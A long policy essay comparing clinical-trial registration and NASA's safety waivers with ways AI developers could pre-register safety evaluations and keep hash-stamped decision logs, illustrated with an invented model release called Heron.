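Drug companies did better than universities and government bodies in both studies, although suspicion of drug companies had led to the registry. The number of trials a sponsor ran made an even bigger difference. In the 2020 study, sponsors with many trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with few. Half of all trials had reported by day 424, 59 days after the deadline. In many cases, the late and missing results look more like neglect than concealment. A large company has staff whose only job is to file such reports, while a hospital doctor who ran one trial may have moved on to another job. But results missing through neglect are just as unavailable to patients, and 1,523 of the 4,209 trials had posted none.

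The law seems to have worked much better for trials that supported an approval. For psychiatric and neurological drugs, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials that fell under the Act with earlier trials that did not. Sponsors had posted results on the registry for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and for all 41 later ones. Among trials without a positive result, 10 of the 29 earlier ones were never published in a journal, while all six later ones were published.

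With only six trials, there would still have been about an 8% chance that all of them would be published if the old rate of non-publication had continued. Turner and colleagues point out that this research covered only "pivotal" trials, a label that companies and regulators often attach afterwards to trials that succeeded. The 100% reporting rate is harder to dismiss. A company that wants approval has to prepare its results for the FDA anyway, so posting them takes little extra work, and the agency would easily spot a gap. A university that doesn't plan to sell anything has no such reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

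### Fines that nobody had to pay

Anderson told The Hospitalist that a sponsor that reported results late could be fined up to $10,000 a day and lose federal research funding. At the maximum rate, a sponsor one year late would owe $3.65 million in fines. But in 2015 the FDA had not begun enforcing the requirement, because the regulations were still pending.

The regulations removed that excuse in 2017, but no fines followed. When the 2020 study came out, Goldacre told Fierce Biotech that his team had identified more than 2,400 trials in breach and that, to their knowledge, the FDA had "never levied a single fine". The agency finalised its guidance on penalties that August. In April 2021 it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to the drug company Acceleron, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

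By January 2022, Turner and colleagues could cite a running total of more than $5 billion in fines that the FDA could have charged but had not collected. Sponsors had little reason to treat these fines as money they owed.

### Publishing the names of late sponsors

The $5 billion figure comes from a public website, run by Goldacre's team, that uses the registry's own data to list each sponsor's overdue trials. DeVito and colleagues thought that such a public audit might help until regulators enforced the law. But the website had been online since early 2018, and they found that compliance stayed flat from that July.

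Europe also requires sponsors to report results, and InSight+, an Australian medical magazine, notes that the same team had found a similar failure there. The team's study of the European register, published in the *BMJ* in 2018, found results for about half of the trials that were due. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68% of their due trials, and universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors for 11%. A tracker for European trials, launched with the study, let anyone look up an institution by name.

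Reporting by British universities improved markedly after that, but they were under pressure from Parliament as well as from the tracker. In January 2019 a House of Commons committee wrote to universities about their missing results and warned that it might question those that failed to catch up. The tracker gave the committee something specific to ask about, and a university could fix its record by posting old results. It is hard to know how much the universities would have done if only researchers had been reading the list, though the American experience suggests it might not have been much.

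### Which AI models have a published safety result

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, but outsiders can at least list the models developers have released. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, did this for nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It counted 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety results it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review (2026), relaying a Reuters report, gives the main figures in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*.

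| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure of any kind | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

That leaves 13 releases with some safety disclosure but no result that clearly belonged to the model. Of the 31 models with a result, 22 had none at launch, when people were deciding whether to use them.

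The figure is low partly because of what SemiAnalysis counted. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each in under six years, and many of these were presumably small variants. If a company tested one member of a family and relied on that result for the rest, the others would count as having no disclosure. A model from 2021 was also far less capable than one from 2026, so a missing test mattered less. The 3.6% is not evidence that Chinese developers are unusually secretive unless somebody counts every American and European release the same way.

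A bigger limitation is that the count cannot separate models that nobody tested from models whose results nobody published. The companies could have tested any of the 813 in private, and there is some evidence that testing happens out of public view. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI), three companies in the SemiAnalysis count. The institute rated nine models as medium risk but anonymised most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. It also runs quarterly tests, and ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes that it does not publicly attribute those scores to companies either. A model could therefore have gone through a serious safety evaluation, had its score published without attribution, and still appear among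 the 813.

Fifteen models are few compared with 813, and an outside institute's tests reveal little about what the companies do themselves. Assuming that most of the 813 had private tests would be as wrong as assuming that none did.

SemiAnalysis would have recorded a model the same way whether its developer had run no safety test, run one with a good result and not bothered to write it up, or run one with a bad result and not disclosed it.

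Medical researchers can do better because they have different lists to compare.

| List | What is on it | What an outsider can count |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Trials that somebody published | Published results only |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Trials that sponsors registered | Results that are overdue |
| The FDA's files on an approved drug | Trials the company submitted | Trials that never reached a journal, and how they turned out |
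| SemiAnalysis's count | Models that developers released | Models with no published safety result, whether or not anyone tested them |

SemiAnalysis had a list of products, whereas the two medical lists that expose missing results are lists of tests. Pre-registered evaluations would provide such a list for AI if each entry had a due date for its result. Developers would also need to make an entry for every release, even if only to state that they had planned no evaluation. An empty result field after the due date would then mean that the developer had planned or started a test and not reported the result. The launch date is a natural deadline, since a safety result is most useful before people start relying on the model.

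The full list would not have to be public. A government AI institute that held the plans could also hold sensitive results and publish only the number and dates of the tests.

Making sure the register was complete would be harder. A drug company has a strong reason to register its trials with the FDA, because it cannot use an unregistered trial to win approval. An AI developer that can release a model without anyone's approval loses nothing by leaving a worrying test unregistered. The register could still expose planned tests that were never reported and releases with no tests at all, but private trial runs would stay hidden unless someone could inspect the developer's computer records.

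## Whether registration changes what people do

Trial registries have let outsiders find switched outcomes and missing results, but whether they have made these problems rarer is less clear. If about a third of trials change their primary outcome, registration may have had no effect, or the share might have been two thirds without it. This matters for AI because a record that helps people detect broken plans but not prevent them is of little use unless somebody checks it and can act on what they find.

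Researchers cannot observe what people who registered would have done without registering. They instead estimate what registration prevents by comparing studies from before and after a rule took effect, or people who registered with people who did not. Most look for fewer positive results, because some positive results come from p-hacking, in which researchers try several outcomes or analyses until one looks statistically significant. A plan fixed in advance should leave less room for this.

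### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

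In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the share of earlier trials that did.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later drugs did not face tougher comparisons. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The funder was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin concluded that their design could not show that registration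 caused the fall.

Their tables contain two more reasons for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress created the registry, so their researchers probably registered well after the work had begun. Benefits also became rarer among trials whose primary outcome was death from any cause, the hardest outcome to manipulate. Three of the five early ones found a benefit, compared with none of the four later ones. Researchers could have made death the primary outcome after seeing the results, but they could hardly have redefined it. The number of trials is tiny, but the drop suggests that something besides registration had changed.

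### Registration with and without a detailed plan

In economics, a researcher can register a trial with a few general entries, or attach a pre-analysis plan that sets out the hypotheses, measures and statistical methods. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) could therefore study the two separately in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*. They used 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021.

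One method was to look at results close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because p-hacking tends to turn results that just miss significance into ones that just reach it. Among these results, those from registered trials were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be significant than those from unregistered trials, a gap that chance could easily explain. But within the registered group, results from trials with a plan were about 10 points less likely to be significant than results from trials without one.

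Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much a significant result improved the chances of publication.

| Trials | How many times as likely a significant result was to be published as a non-significant one |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with a plan | 1.38 |

Trials registered without a plan look worse than unregistered ones, though the two groups should look alike if registering without a plan had no effect. The difference may be noise, or a bare registration may shield weak work from some scrutiny. Researchers who register without a plan may also differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Unmeasured differences could also help explain the encouraging result, because conscientious researchers may be more likely both to write a full plan and to resist p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for journals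 and some author characteristics, but they acknowledge that researchers probably do not choose at random whether to register. They also counted a trial as registered if the entry predated the end of the trial, so some researchers may have filed their plans late.

In the revised version of their paper, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) kept both conclusions. They found that registrations often lack "sufficient detail to constrain meaningfully the actions and decisions of researchers". A 2025 preprint, *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, sets a stricter standard, as its title indicates. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be registering the software that runs and grades the test.

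The 2022 paper also cites an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys, who looked at medical journals before and after the journals began requiring registration. They found no change in how results were distributed around the significance threshold. This is another reason not to attribute the whole fall in positive heart trials to registration.

### Plans that psychologists did not follow

In psychology, several teams have checked whether researchers follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The journal awarded these badges without reviewing the plans. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details,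 such as a statistical method.

Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan throughout and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the authors had not fully disclosed. These departures most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). The comparison was difficult because authors changed their terms between plan and paper, for example from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias". Where the plan was too vague to be sure, Claesen and colleagues assumed the authors had followed it.

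Larger studies found much the same. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that researchers frequently departed from their plans without disclosing it, and that the plans often lacked methodological detail. Researchers who used a more comprehensive template typically wrote plans that were easier for others to follow. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared 459 plans with the resulting articles. About half of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, and slightly more added a new one, but the paper did not find enough evidence that added or altered hypotheses were more likely to have significant results than the others. Many of these researchers may have been careless about their plans without taking advantage of this to get better results.

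These studies have no comparison group, so they cannot measure prevention. The same researchers might have strayed much further without a plan. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a summary by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues for a 2025 congress on peer review, reports a more direct test, which matched 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The share of positive results was 69% in the registered studies and 68% in the others, and the team concluded that registration "did not appear to prevent P hacking".

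This result is less decisive than it looks. The 99% confidence interval for the true share in the registered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. For registered studies they counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis, while for the others they counted nearly every result that the authors had not labelled as a check or as exploratory. Less important results are probably positive less often, so including them in the second group may have hidden a difference.

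The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Of the registered studies, 55% reported a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, compared with 23% of the others. Writing a plan may have made researchers think about sample size, but careful researchers may also be more likely both to register a study and to report a power analysis.

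A more recent comparison points the other way. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, looked at a registry for parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities such as telepathy. Only 16% of registered studies had significant results, compared with 46.6% of unregistered ones. Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if these abilities do not exist, a study with one honest test at the 5% level should get a significant result only about one time in twenty. However, the unregistered studies had all appeared in journals, which tend to prefer significant results, so part of the gap may exist because unregistered studies that found nothing were never published.

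### When a journal commits before the results

A registered report goes further than ordinary registration. Researchers send their plan to a journal, whose reviewers and editors decide whether to accept the study before any data exist. The journal then publishes accepted studies whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. Researchers can make only minor changes later, with an editor's approval, but may add unplanned analyses at the end. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

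In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. They judged each paper by the first hypothesis it tested. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* gives their main result, that this hypothesis lacked support in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary papers. It also cites a count by Allen and Mehler, who found null results in 60% of registered reports, five times the rate in regular articles.

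Some of this gap must come from what journals print, because a guarantee of publication gets null results published that otherwise would not be. Some may come from researchers having less reason to p-hack once publication is certain. A comparison of published papers cannot separate the two. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as a famous finding they expect not to replicate, because it is one of the few ways to be sure of publishing a null result.

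Even so, the journal's commitment seems to matter. Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021), counted registered reports as registered studies and found fewer positive results in registered psychology studies than in unregistered ones. The comparison of 193 pairs excluded registered reports and found no difference.

Registered reports also make departures from the plan easy to see. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that their reviewers evaluate both the plan and the finished paper. With ordinary registration, a reviewer has to look up the plan, and few seem to do so. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 registered articles in PLOS journals, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration in their reports and 10% discussed how it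 related to the final paper. In sports science, more than two thirds of registered articles contained hypotheses that were not in the plan.

### What goes with an effect

| Comparison | Detailed plan | Outsider involved before the results | Check against the plan | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, registration alone | Often not | No | Unknown | None found |
| Psychology, ordinary registration | Varied | No | Probably rare | None found |
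| Economics, registration with a plan | Yes | No | Unknown | About 10 points fewer results just over the line than with registration alone |
| Heart trials from 2000 | Outcomes registered, sometimes late | A public funder, in most trials | Unknown | 8% positive, against 57% before |
| Registered reports in psychology | Yes | A journal, which promises to publish | Yes, by reviewers | 44% positive, against 96% in ordinary papers |

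The evidence is strongest for detail and for an outsider who commits in advance. It is weaker for a reader who checks, because the studies tested checking only as part of the registered report. Still, people seem to have little reason to follow a plan they expect nobody to read. None of the studies assigned registration at random, so all of these effects could be smaller than they look.

Researchers can try out analyses first and then register the one that worked, even when the plan is detailed and someone checks it. The philosopher Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking".

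### How an AI release differs from a trial

These studies mostly checked for an excess of positive results, whereas AI developers usually hope for negative ones. A detailed plan should limit selective testing in either direction, but a developer could still register a weak test and follow the plan perfectly.

The larger samples in psychology may be the most relevant finding for AI, even though the researchers were mainly looking for something else. If registration gets developers to work out in advance how many attempts they need to detect a dangerous ability, it could prevent false reassurance even if it does nothing about p-hacking. A registry could encourage this by refusing plans that don't include the calculation. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found no bunching of results above the significance threshold in registered trials that discussed statistical power, though they had not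 planned this analysis and labelled it exploratory.

#### The developer is tester, judge and seller

The heart trials had a public funder with no product to sell, and Kaplan and Irvin warn that their conclusions may not apply to trials sponsored by industry. A drug company runs its own trials, but the FDA decides whether it can sell the drug. An AI developer typically designs and runs its own tests, decides what the results mean, and earns money from the release.

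Registered reports deal with a similar conflict by having the journal promise to publish a study whatever the results, so the researcher's reward doesn't depend on them. AI developers cannot copy this directly, because the decision to release a model should depend on its test results. The developer will therefore always have a reason to prefer some results over others.

Unlike the developer, the people who do the testing could be rewarded regardless of the result. A developer could pay an outside laboratory in advance and guarantee its right to publish. A government AI institute could review the plan and state beforehand what it would conclude from each possible result. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it could no longer choose the interpretation after seeing the scores.

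A plan may also help the company's safety staff. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a plan can protect researchers from partners who want a programme to look effective. Similarly, a safety team could point to a registered rule if a manager asked for a more favourable interpretation of a bad score. This would only work if the manager could not change the rule.

#### Launch dates and changing models

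Someone writing a registered report can wait for reviewers before starting the study, but an AI developer may have only weeks for all its testing while competitors prepare their own releases. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model met its Critical threshold. If outsiders had to approve changes to a plan on that schedule, they would need to be on call and answer within hours. Otherwise, staff would probably make the change first and explain it later, if at all.

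Developers also keep changing their models. Brodeur and colleagues note that researchers may be unable to follow a plan strictly in an unstable environment, and an AI company is certainly an unstable environment before a launch. Even in much more stable conditions, 25 of the 27 psychology studies departed from their plans in some way.

Nearly every registered AI evaluation would therefore depart from its plan in some way, so the number of departures would be a poor measure of a developer's conduct. A checker would need to ask whether each change could have affected the conclusion, for example by moving a result from "unclear" to "ruled out". In one of the psychology studies, the researchers mistakenly tested 81 children instead of the planned 80, which could hardly have affected the conclusion, but dropping the ten hardest hacking tasks from a test of 100 could matter a great deal.

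#### Finding out whether it works

The first AI companies to register their evaluations would probably be the most careful ones, so comparing them with the rest would make registration look more effective than it is. A developer that runs dozens of evaluations for each release could avoid this problem by registering detailed plans for a random half of them, an experiment that would be difficult in medicine. Outsiders could then repeat all the evaluations, without knowing which were registered, and compare how often the developer's own results had been too reassuring in each half.

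If the same staff ran both halves of the experiment, habits from the registered half could spread to the other, which would make registration look less useful than it is. The developer would also know that outsiders were going to repeat its tests, which might improve its behaviour more than registration does. Still, random assignment would remove the self-selection that weakens nearly all of the existing evidence.

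#### Decisions that come after the plan

A registry of plans can reveal skipped evaluations. Waived mitigations and releases made on ambiguous results are harder to detect this way, because the developer may face those decisions only after filing its plan.

Suppose a developer finds, three days before launching a model, that the model's misuse monitor misses half of the test attacks. Staff could delay the launch, limit access to the model, or launch on time and repair the monitor later. If the developer's plan listed every required mitigation, an outsider could at least see afterwards that one was not working at launch. But someone would have to record the reasons for going ahead, the objections staff raised and the name of the person who approved the launch during those three days, because none of these existed when the developer wrote the plan.

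## Decision logs and the history of recorded waivers

Staff write a decision log as they make each decision, so unlike a pre-registered plan, it can cover choices that nobody foresaw, such as how to respond to a fault that the developer finds in its misuse monitor three days before launch. The plan and the log are most useful together. After a release, an outsider should be able to find every planned test and mitigation in either the system card or the log, and can ask about any that appear in neither.

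### What goes into an entry

A useful entry has eight fields:

- Requirement: the exact sentence in the safety framework or plan that called for the step, or the usual practice that did.
- Omission: what staff left out, and for which version of the model.
- Reason: why they left it out, including commercial reasons such as a launch date.
- Evidence: the results they had at the time, including any that pointed the other way.
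- Substitute measures: what they did instead to measure or reduce the risk.
- Decider: the person who approved the omission.
- Dissent: who disagreed and why, or a statement that nobody did.
- Expiry: the date when the permission lapses, or an event that triggers an earlier review.

The same form works when a company decides that a requirement doesn't apply, as OpenAI and xAI did in their disputed releases. Staff then use the omission field to record how they interpreted the rule. A public version of the log could give job titles instead of names.

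### Three entries from an invented release

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron on 12 March, with these three entries in its log.

| Field | Skipped evaluation, 2 March | Waived mitigation, 9 March | Release on an ambiguous result, 11 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The plan calls for outside experts to run a virology test on the final version | The framework requires a misuse monitor that catches 90% of test attacks | Under the plan, an unclear hacking score counts as a crossed threshold, and the developer must filter hacking requests |
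| Omission | The experts tested only the February version | The monitor catches 50 of 100 test attacks | Heron launches without the filter |
| Reason | The final version had only one more week of training, on writing style | Repairs will take two weeks, and the company has promised customers a launch date | The filter blocks 12% of ordinary coding requests |
| Evidence | The two versions score within a point of each other on three biology quizzes | The results of the 100 attacks | Heron solved 15 of 100 tasks, and the threshold is 20% |
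| Substitute measures | The quizzes | A cap on requests from new accounts | The misuse monitor |
| Decider | Head of evaluations | Chief executive | Head of research |
| Dissent | One biologist thinks the quizzes are too easy to show a difference | The head of safeguards wanted to delay the launch | None |
| Expiry | The experts test the final version by 2 April | 26 March. If the monitor still falls short, only verified customers keep access | Staff run a 400-task test by 9 April |

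For the skipped virology test, an outsider could compare the entry with the plan, look for the February result in the system card, and check whether the new result appears by 2 April. They could also give the quizzes to the released model. If Heron answers nearly every question correctly, that would support the biologist's point, because two versions can readily tie on a quiz that is too easy for both.

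The waived monitor is easier to investigate. Anyone can open a new account and find out whether the cap exists. After 26 March, outside testers can repeat the attacks or check whether unverified customers have lost access.

For the ambiguous hacking result, a reader can recalculate the confidence interval and confirm that it includes the 20% threshold. They might also ask why staff didn't run the larger test before the launch. But the biggest problem is visible only to someone who reads two entries together, because each decision might look reasonable by itself. The head of research relied on the misuse monitor to make up for the missing filter, two days after the chief executive had accepted that the monitor missed half of the attacks.

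Outsiders would have to take the company's word that the stated reasons were the real ones, and "None" in the dissent field might mean only that nobody asked for objections.

### Fixing the date and content with a hash

If the developer had published the second entry on 9 March, attackers would have learned that the monitor was missing half of their attempts, but keeping the entry private until the repair would have let the developer rewrite it in the meantime. The developer can avoid both problems with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file.

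With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint is always 64 characters long, however large the file. A tiny change to the file produces a completely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to work out an unknown file from its hash. The developer would use it like this:

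1. Staff finish the entry and add a long random number to the file. Without this number, an outsider could guess likely wordings, hash each one and look for a match.
2. On the same day, they publish the hash somewhere that the company cannot alter, such as a newspaper or a government AI institute's register.
3. Once the monitor works, they publish the file itself, including the random number.
4. Anyone can now hash the file and compare the result with the one from 9 March. If they match, the company had written exactly this text by that date. If someone has since changed even a comma, they will differ.

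The hash proves only that the text existed by 9 March. The chief executive could have made the decision a week earlier, and the entry could be entirely false.

Staff can protect the order of the log by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If they later deleted the second entry, the third would contain a hash that matched no entry. But if they had also skipped a test on 6 March and never recorded it, the three existing entries would still link correctly, because the chain covers only the files that staff put into it. A hash therefore cannot prove that a log is complete. As with registered plans, the company could also publish hashes of several versions and reveal only the most flattering one, though a single official register would make this harder.

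An auditor testing whether a log is complete needs records that the company keeps for other purposes, such as computer records of test runs and invoices from outside testers. The auditor could also pick items from the plan at random and trace each one to the system card or the log. If 10% of the items in a long plan were missing from both, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 96% of the time. Sampling would not reveal a decision about something that was never in the plan.

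### Seven waivers for one launch constraint

NASA recorded safety waivers throughout the space shuttle programme. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with pairs of rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that 0.171 inches of the ring had eroded, nearly twice the maximum that Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had calculated. The backup ring had held but was also damaged.

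Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint remained in force until staff had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row and again for Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

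Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself and had the authority to waive it. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review before each flight and checking that it was within past experience. This interpretation reduced a rule against launching to a requirement to review the data.

His substitute measure was a leak test at a higher pressure to check whether the main ring could seal. The test also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could then reach them in concentrated jets. At the original test pressure, 12% of flights had damage or leaks at the nozzle rings, rising to 56% after the first increase in pressure and 88% after the second. Mulloy agreed under questioning that the test could cause the problem he was worried about.

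Few people knew about the waivers. NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers. But according to the Presidential Commission, neither the programme manager nor Jesse Moore, who chaired the final readiness review, had heard of the O-ring constraint. The readiness papers for Challenger were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. Thiokol officials testified that they hadn't known of the constraint either, although their company's letters cited the number of the report that contained it.

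The constraint came from damage to a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, which connects two sections of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis of the nozzle joint was wrong, the analysis of the field joint was suspect too. When she asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint, he replied that he hadn't really thought about it. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If a model passes a test that staff had thought too hard for it, they should also reconsider other conclusions that rest on the same assumptions.

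In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted staff to close old problems, especially those open for more than six months. Thiokol then proposed closing the O-ring problem. It gave 17 reasons, including tests it had not yet done, but conceded that a full solution was some time away. Mulloy and a colleague said they had rejected the proposal, but two entries in the problem report wrongly recorded the problem as resolved or closed. An expiry date can likewise tempt staff to close entries just to clear the list. When an entry expires, the company should have to meet the requirement or make a new decision with new evidence.

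The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that NASA would have launched Challenger if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Those facts included both the waivers and the objections of Thiokol's engineers, who had warned the night before against launching in such cold weather. It is therefore hard to know whether word of the waivers alone would have stopped the launch.

### How recorded exceptions became normal

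The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the Challenger launch. She expected to find misconduct, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake. When she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations, she found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, gives the waivers as an example. The Commission had treated them as reckless, but a waiver was a formal procedure at NASA. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Commission's finding that staff broke a reporting rule, since Mulloy could have followed the waiver procedure without news of the waivers reaching senior managers.

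Vaughan called what happened the normalization of deviance. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flight's success seemed to confirm their judgement, and they gradually accepted more erosion. Information also lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy, so senior managers had little chance of noticing the trend.

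A serious argument against decision logs is that a signed entry can make an exception feel legitimate. The tenth exception is easier to sign than the first because nothing went wrong after the first nine. If Heron's developer renewed its monitor waiver every two weeks, staff might soon regard a monitor that misses half of all attacks as normal.

Each renewal form should state how many times the company has already waived the requirement, and compare the current situation with the original requirement, not with the last waiver. A more senior person, or someone outside the project, should also have to approve each renewal. These measures would make drift easier to see, but people who believe a risk is acceptable may keep approving renewals.

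### Thousands of waivers before Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA had plenty of records but still struggled to use them. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77%), because it could not redesign or replace the parts. Over 1,100 of these waivers (more than 36%) had gone unreviewed for the previous ten years. The waivers were in a database that only the most expert users could search effectively.

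The foam problem was partly missing from the same database. Staff entered foam strikes only when managers had formally declared them "in-flight anomalies", so anyone looking for a trend would have underestimated it. NASA also had a hazard report on debris strikes, but the Board considered it useless for making decisions. An AI developer could hide a trend in the same way if staff logged only omissions that a manager had already classified as important.

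The reasoning behind waivers was another problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes a 1988 review that found NASA had few consistent criteria for approving waivers, and that the written justifications seemed biased towards showing that a design was safe, "sometimes ignoring significant evidence to the contrary". The evidence field in a log should therefore include unfavourable results, and someone other than the author should check that it does.

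NASA also analysed most hazards one component at a time, and in 2001 it stopped requiring its contractor to study how hazards might interact across the whole shuttle. Heron's log has the same weakness on a small scale, because one entry relies on a monitor that another entry records as faulty. Before a release, one person should read all the open entries together and judge their combined risk.

### Keeping the burden manageable

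The most practical objection to decision logs is that they take time, and most entries would fall in the busiest days before a launch. Writing the entries takes little time, since each of Heron's is under a hundred words. Finding the right person to approve a decision and arguing about the evidence take longer, but a careful company would do much of this anyway. If staff have to delay a launch because nobody will sign a waiver, the log has arguably served its purpose.

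The burden on readers may be greater. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that a two-year review after the Columbia accident had reduced the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. This count was broader than the Board's, and not all of the remaining waivers concerned the most critical systems. Many of the discarded waivers covered parts that no longer flew or that NASA had since redesigned. Others were duplicates, sometimes hundreds for a single type of problem. Safety experts told NASA that the waivers were so numerous and old that managers could not understand all the risks they were accepting.

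The figures came from NASA, which wanted to show that it was ready to fly again, and deleting waivers does not make a shuttle safer. But if roughly nine in ten waivers were out of date or redundant, the important ones must have been very hard to find.

Expiry dates would prevent much of this. Suppose a developer makes 20 entries per release and six releases a year. Without expiry dates, it would have 600 open entries after five years. If every entry expired after 90 days and staff renewed none, only about 30 would be open at any time. Frequent renewals would raise that number, but a long list of them would be a warning sign.

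Developers could also keep minor entries short. One line might have been enough for the CVE-Bench challenges that OpenAI left out. A full entry makes sense when the omission could have affected the release decision or the required mitigations. Staff may be tempted to call an important omission minor, so an auditor should sample the short entries too.

### Recording that a rule does not apply

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* requires a company that changes the European railway system to consider how the change could affect safety. If the change is significant, the company must carry out a full risk assessment, which an independent body then examines. If the change is not significant, the company can skip these steps but must keep "adequate documentation" to justify its decision.

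Unless national rules define a significant change, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria, which would also suit an updated AI model.

| Criterion | Question for a railway | Equivalent question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | What is the credible worst case if the system fails? | How much harm could the model do if the earlier safety results no longer hold? |
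| Novelty | Is the change new to the industry or to this company? | Does the update use a new method of training or reasoning? |
| Complexity | How complex is the change? | How many parts of the system does it affect? |
| Monitoring | Can staff monitor the change and step in throughout its life? | Can the developer see how people use the model? |
| Reversibility | Can the railway go back to the old system? | Can the developer withdraw the update? If it has published the weights, it cannot |
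| Additionality | How much do all the recent "not significant" changes add up to? | How different is the model from the last version that had a full evaluation? |

The last criterion is especially relevant to AI. Meta exempts minor modifications from a new report, but ten of them could add up to a major one, even if each decision to skip a report was reasonable at the time. A developer could guard against this by comparing every update with the last fully evaluated version.

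A similar rule would have clarified the dispute over Google's Deep Think. Google would have needed a document, dated before the upgrade, explaining why the upgrade did not trigger the framework and which earlier tests still applied. The Midas Project could then have asked for the document, and Google would have been less likely to give an explanation it soon had to change.

Under the railway rule, the independent body examines only significant changes, so a company that wrongly calls a change insignificant also avoids the people most likely to notice the mistake. The company must keep its justification but does not have to publish it. For AI, an outside reviewer should therefore look at some of the cases where a company decided that a rule did not apply, as well as the waivers it acknowledged.

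### Explanations that explain nothing

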